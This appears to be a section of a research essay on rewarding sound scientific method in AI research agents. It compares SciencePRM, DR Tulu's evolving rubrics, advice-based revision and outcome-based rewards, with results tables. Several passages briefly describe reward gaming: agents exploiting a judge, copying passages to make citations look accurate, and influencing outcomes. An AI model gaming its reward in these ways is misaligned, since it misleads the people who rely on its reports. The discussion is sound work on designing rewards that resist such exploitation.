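Data analysis has rules that apply whatever the result. If a biologist compares 20,000 genes between two groups and accepts every difference that has at most a 5% chance of arising by luck, about 1,000 genes will seem to differ even if none do. A correction for multiple tests is therefore good method, and a judge can check for it without knowing which genes really differ.

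Ma (2026), in *SciencePRM*, a solo student project for a Stanford course, rewarded rules of this kind. A 14-billion-parameter agent analysed gene-expression data by writing Python over as many as ten turns. Software scored each step on six checks:

- whether the agent had normalised the data suitably
- whether it had misused raw counts
- whether its statistical test suited the data
- whether it had corrected for multiple tests
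- whether information had leaked from training data to test data
- whether the numbers in its final claims appeared in its results

The step's reward was 0.2 times its average score on these and three more basic checks. Ma also trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to replace the rules.

Every version also received a reward for the correct final answer, so the project didn't test training on method alone. The baselines were the answer reward alone and a step reward that checked only whether the code ran and used real data. The table shows the share of 24 test tasks solved, averaged over three training runs.

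| Step reward | Before training | Best of seven tests | After 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| Code runs and uses the data | 22.2% | 50.0% | 20.8% |
| Validity, by rules | 26.4% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
| Validity, by trained judge | 15.3% | 52.8% | 36.1% |

Checking validity did better than checking execution at the end of training, but neither beat the answer reward alone. These figures are noisy. All the versions started from the same model and chose their most likely output at test time, so they should have scored about the same before training, but their scores in the first column differed by 14 points.

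Ma attributes the validity agent's decline after its peak to training too hard against the judge's score, but the agent with no step reward declined just as much. The validity reward did keep training going when final answers gave no signal. All 60 steps produced an update, compared with about 37 with the answer reward alone.

On BiomniBench-DA, where another model grades the whole analysis against experts' rubrics, the two validity agents met 48% and 52% of the criteria, compared with 25% for the answer-only agent and 22% for the untrained one. The gap suggests that the step reward improved the agent's method, but much of it may be chance. Ma also trained an agent with a faulty judge that returned no usable score on 98% of steps. That agent received almost no step reward, so its training signal was close to the answer-only agent's, yet it met 43% of the criteria.

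DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter research agent, learned from written criteria on a much larger scale. Its developers, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), first had it imitate about 16,000 transcripts from GPT-5. They then trained it with GRPO on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers and have no answer key. Their method, reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics, works as follows:

1. For most questions, the software searches the web before training, and a language model writes a first set of criteria from the results. The rest come with criteria from an existing dataset.
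2. The agent makes several attempts at the question.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the attempts, including what they found, and writes new criteria. Some reward strengths that the existing criteria miss, and others penalise bad habits such as copying passages word for word to make citations look accurate.
4. GPT-4.1 mini scores each final answer at 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, divided by the total of the positive weights.
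5. The software drops the new criteria that don't separate the attempts and keeps those that separate them best.

On the iron question, one attempt might find a trial about side effects that the others missed. A new criterion could then reward any answer that covers side effects. There are also smaller rewards for format, searching and citations.

The criteria score the finished answer rather than the steps, so DR Tulu's main reward is for a good report and only partly for sound method. Averaged over four benchmarks of long answers, the starting model scored 31.9 with search, 53.9 after imitation and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's deep research agent scored 64.9, though Shao and colleagues tested it on only 100 questions on two of the benchmarks. These benchmarks also score answers against rubrics, which people wrote or checked. The gain shows that an agent trained on a model's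 criteria can also satisfy people's criteria, but a report that satisfies them can still reach a wrong conclusion.

General norms helped much less than specific ones. Shao and colleagues trained an agent for 500 steps with one general rubric for all questions, and its average score rose only from 54.7 to 54.8, with declines on three of the four benchmarks. Criteria written for each question raised the average to 55.6 without a web search and 56.7 with one. Updating the criteria during training added up to two more points in a longer run. These results weaken the case for using a short list of research norms as the reward everywhere, although SciencePRM's rules were also general and could distinguish between some analyses.

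### Whether agents can use advice about method

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents write better reports when someone points out weaknesses in their research. The study did not train any models. Three models each wrote reports on 50 tasks from DRACO, a benchmark with expert rubrics, and then revised them.

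In one condition, the agent reviewed its own report without help. In the other, GPT-4.1 was given the rubric criteria that the report had met and missed, and it wrote advice on which areas to investigate further and what evidence to look for. It was told not to repeat the criteria.

| Model | First report | After reviewing its own work | After advice | After a second round of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
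| GPT-4.1 mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

Agents that reviewed their own work searched more but improved little, whereas advice raised scores by 8 to 15 points. For one report on detecting deepfakes, the advice was to consult the legislation itself and not just summaries of policy. The revised report described the relevant article of the EU's AI Act, and its score rose from 50 to 79.

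In a financial task, by contrast, the agent couldn't find a figure it needed, dropped some correct figures while rewriting and scored lower than before. Such omissions were common in the second round because the software has the agent rewrite the whole report each time. GPT-4.1 no longer met 24% of the criteria it had met before.

The advice came from the same rubric that scored the reports, and more than half of the rubric's criteria concern specific facts. GPT-4.1 could therefore use the rubric to identify what each report was missing. The experiment shows that agents can act on good advice about method, but not that a judge could give such advice without the rubric. Sabharwal and colleagues could test this by giving GPT-4.1 only the question and a record of the agent's research. If most of the gain remained, the same judge might also be able to provide a training reward for open questions.

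### Relying on transfer

The second route trains agents on questions with checkable answers and assumes that careful searching carries over to questions without them. Results on DR Tulu's benchmarks are mixed. Three agents trained mainly on short, checkable questions averaged 14.9 (Search-R1, 7 billion parameters), 44.4 (WebExplorer-8B) and 50.0 (Tongyi DeepResearch). An untrained 8-billion-parameter model with search scored 31.9, so such training doesn't always produce bad reports. These scores understate what the agents found, because none of them cites sources and one benchmark gives citations a lot of weight.

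Shao and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison from the imitation stage. Removing the long-answer examples substantially lowered scores on long answers, while removing the short-answer examples left those scores almost unchanged. Practice at short answers therefore didn't replace practice at long ones. But imitation isn't outcome-based reinforcement learning, and part of the drop may reflect weaker report writing rather than weaker judgment of evidence.

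Developers could run a better test by training one agent on short factual questions and another on the same number of rubric-scored questions. They could then ask both for one-line verdicts on questions that require weighing conflicting evidence, such as whether a treatment works. Experts would already need to know the right verdicts. If the first agent did as well as the second, developers could rely on checkable questions and avoid the flaws of a rubric judge.

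### Waiting for the outcome

Some conclusions that cannot be checked now can be checked later. The inflation figure for next month will eventually be published, and another laboratory may repeat an experiment within a year or two. A trainer could save the agent's conclusions and reward them then. To avoid the wait, the trainer could instead use recently resolved questions, with a model trained before the outcome and a search tool limited to earlier documents.

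A single outcome is weak evidence about method, because an event given a well-reasoned forecast of 70% should still fail to happen three times in ten. A developer would need about 180 resolved questions per agent to separate one that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 60% of the time by two standard errors. Scoring the probabilities that agents state gives more information per question. Under squared error, a forecast of 70% receives a penalty of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and over many forecasts an agent does best by stating its true confidence.

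Waiting for the outcome is a delayed final-answer reward, so it brings back the credit-assignment problem and rewards lucky guesses. When a replication fails, the error may be in the replication rather than the original experiment. If the agent can influence the result, for example because a government follows its advice, it can again take the shortcuts that worry Farquhar and colleagues. For the 30-year questions that motivated Ought, outcomes will arrive too late to train any current system.

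### Hiding the answer from the judge

For a reward based on method, a developer can run a direct test on questions whose answers someone knows but the judge doesn't:

1. Collect questions with reliable answers that the judge could not have learned, such as unpublished results or trials that finished after its training.
2. Have an agent attempt each question several times, and have the judge score the method of each attempt.
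3. Reveal the answers and check whether the attempts with higher scores were right more often. Compare the judge's choice with a random one and with the most common answer.
4. Train an agent on the judge's scores, then measure its accuracy on new questions with hidden answers.

Lightman and colleagues' step-trained judge passed the first three steps in mathematics, and Ma ran a small version in biology. Ma's judge chose among eight attempts at each of 24 tasks without access to the answers. It chose a correct attempt 45.8% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a random choice. The highest possible score was 66.7%, because the other tasks had no correct attempt. The gain over random choice was 48 points on the shortest tasks but only 3 on the longest, which are most like real research. The judge had also trained on the same kinds of task, and it scored flawed steps at about 0.7 to 0.8 on average,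 compared with 0.95 for sound ones.

The fourth step is harder to pass because the agent can learn to exploit the judge. DR Tulu offers some encouraging evidence. Its reinforcement learning used only long questions with no answer key, yet its average accuracy on three sets of short questions with known answers rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, with most of the gain coming from one set, WebWalkerQA. But Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward during training didn't always mean higher scores on their benchmarks, so a developer can't judge progress by the reward alone.

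A judge may also recognise the right conclusion and score the method accordingly, which would in effect make its score a final-answer reward. To detect this, a developer could show the judge only the question and the conclusion. If its scores predicted correctness as well as they did when it saw the method, they would not be measuring method.

Questions with hidden answers may be easier than open ones, since someone has already settled them. Simulated data avoids part of this problem. A researcher can plant an effect of known size in a dataset, along with the confounding and missing records that make real data hard to interpret, and check whether agents with better method scores recover it. This tests how well an agent analyses data, but not how well it finds and weighs published evidence, so testing a research agent would also require questions based on finished trials whose results haven't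 been reported yet.
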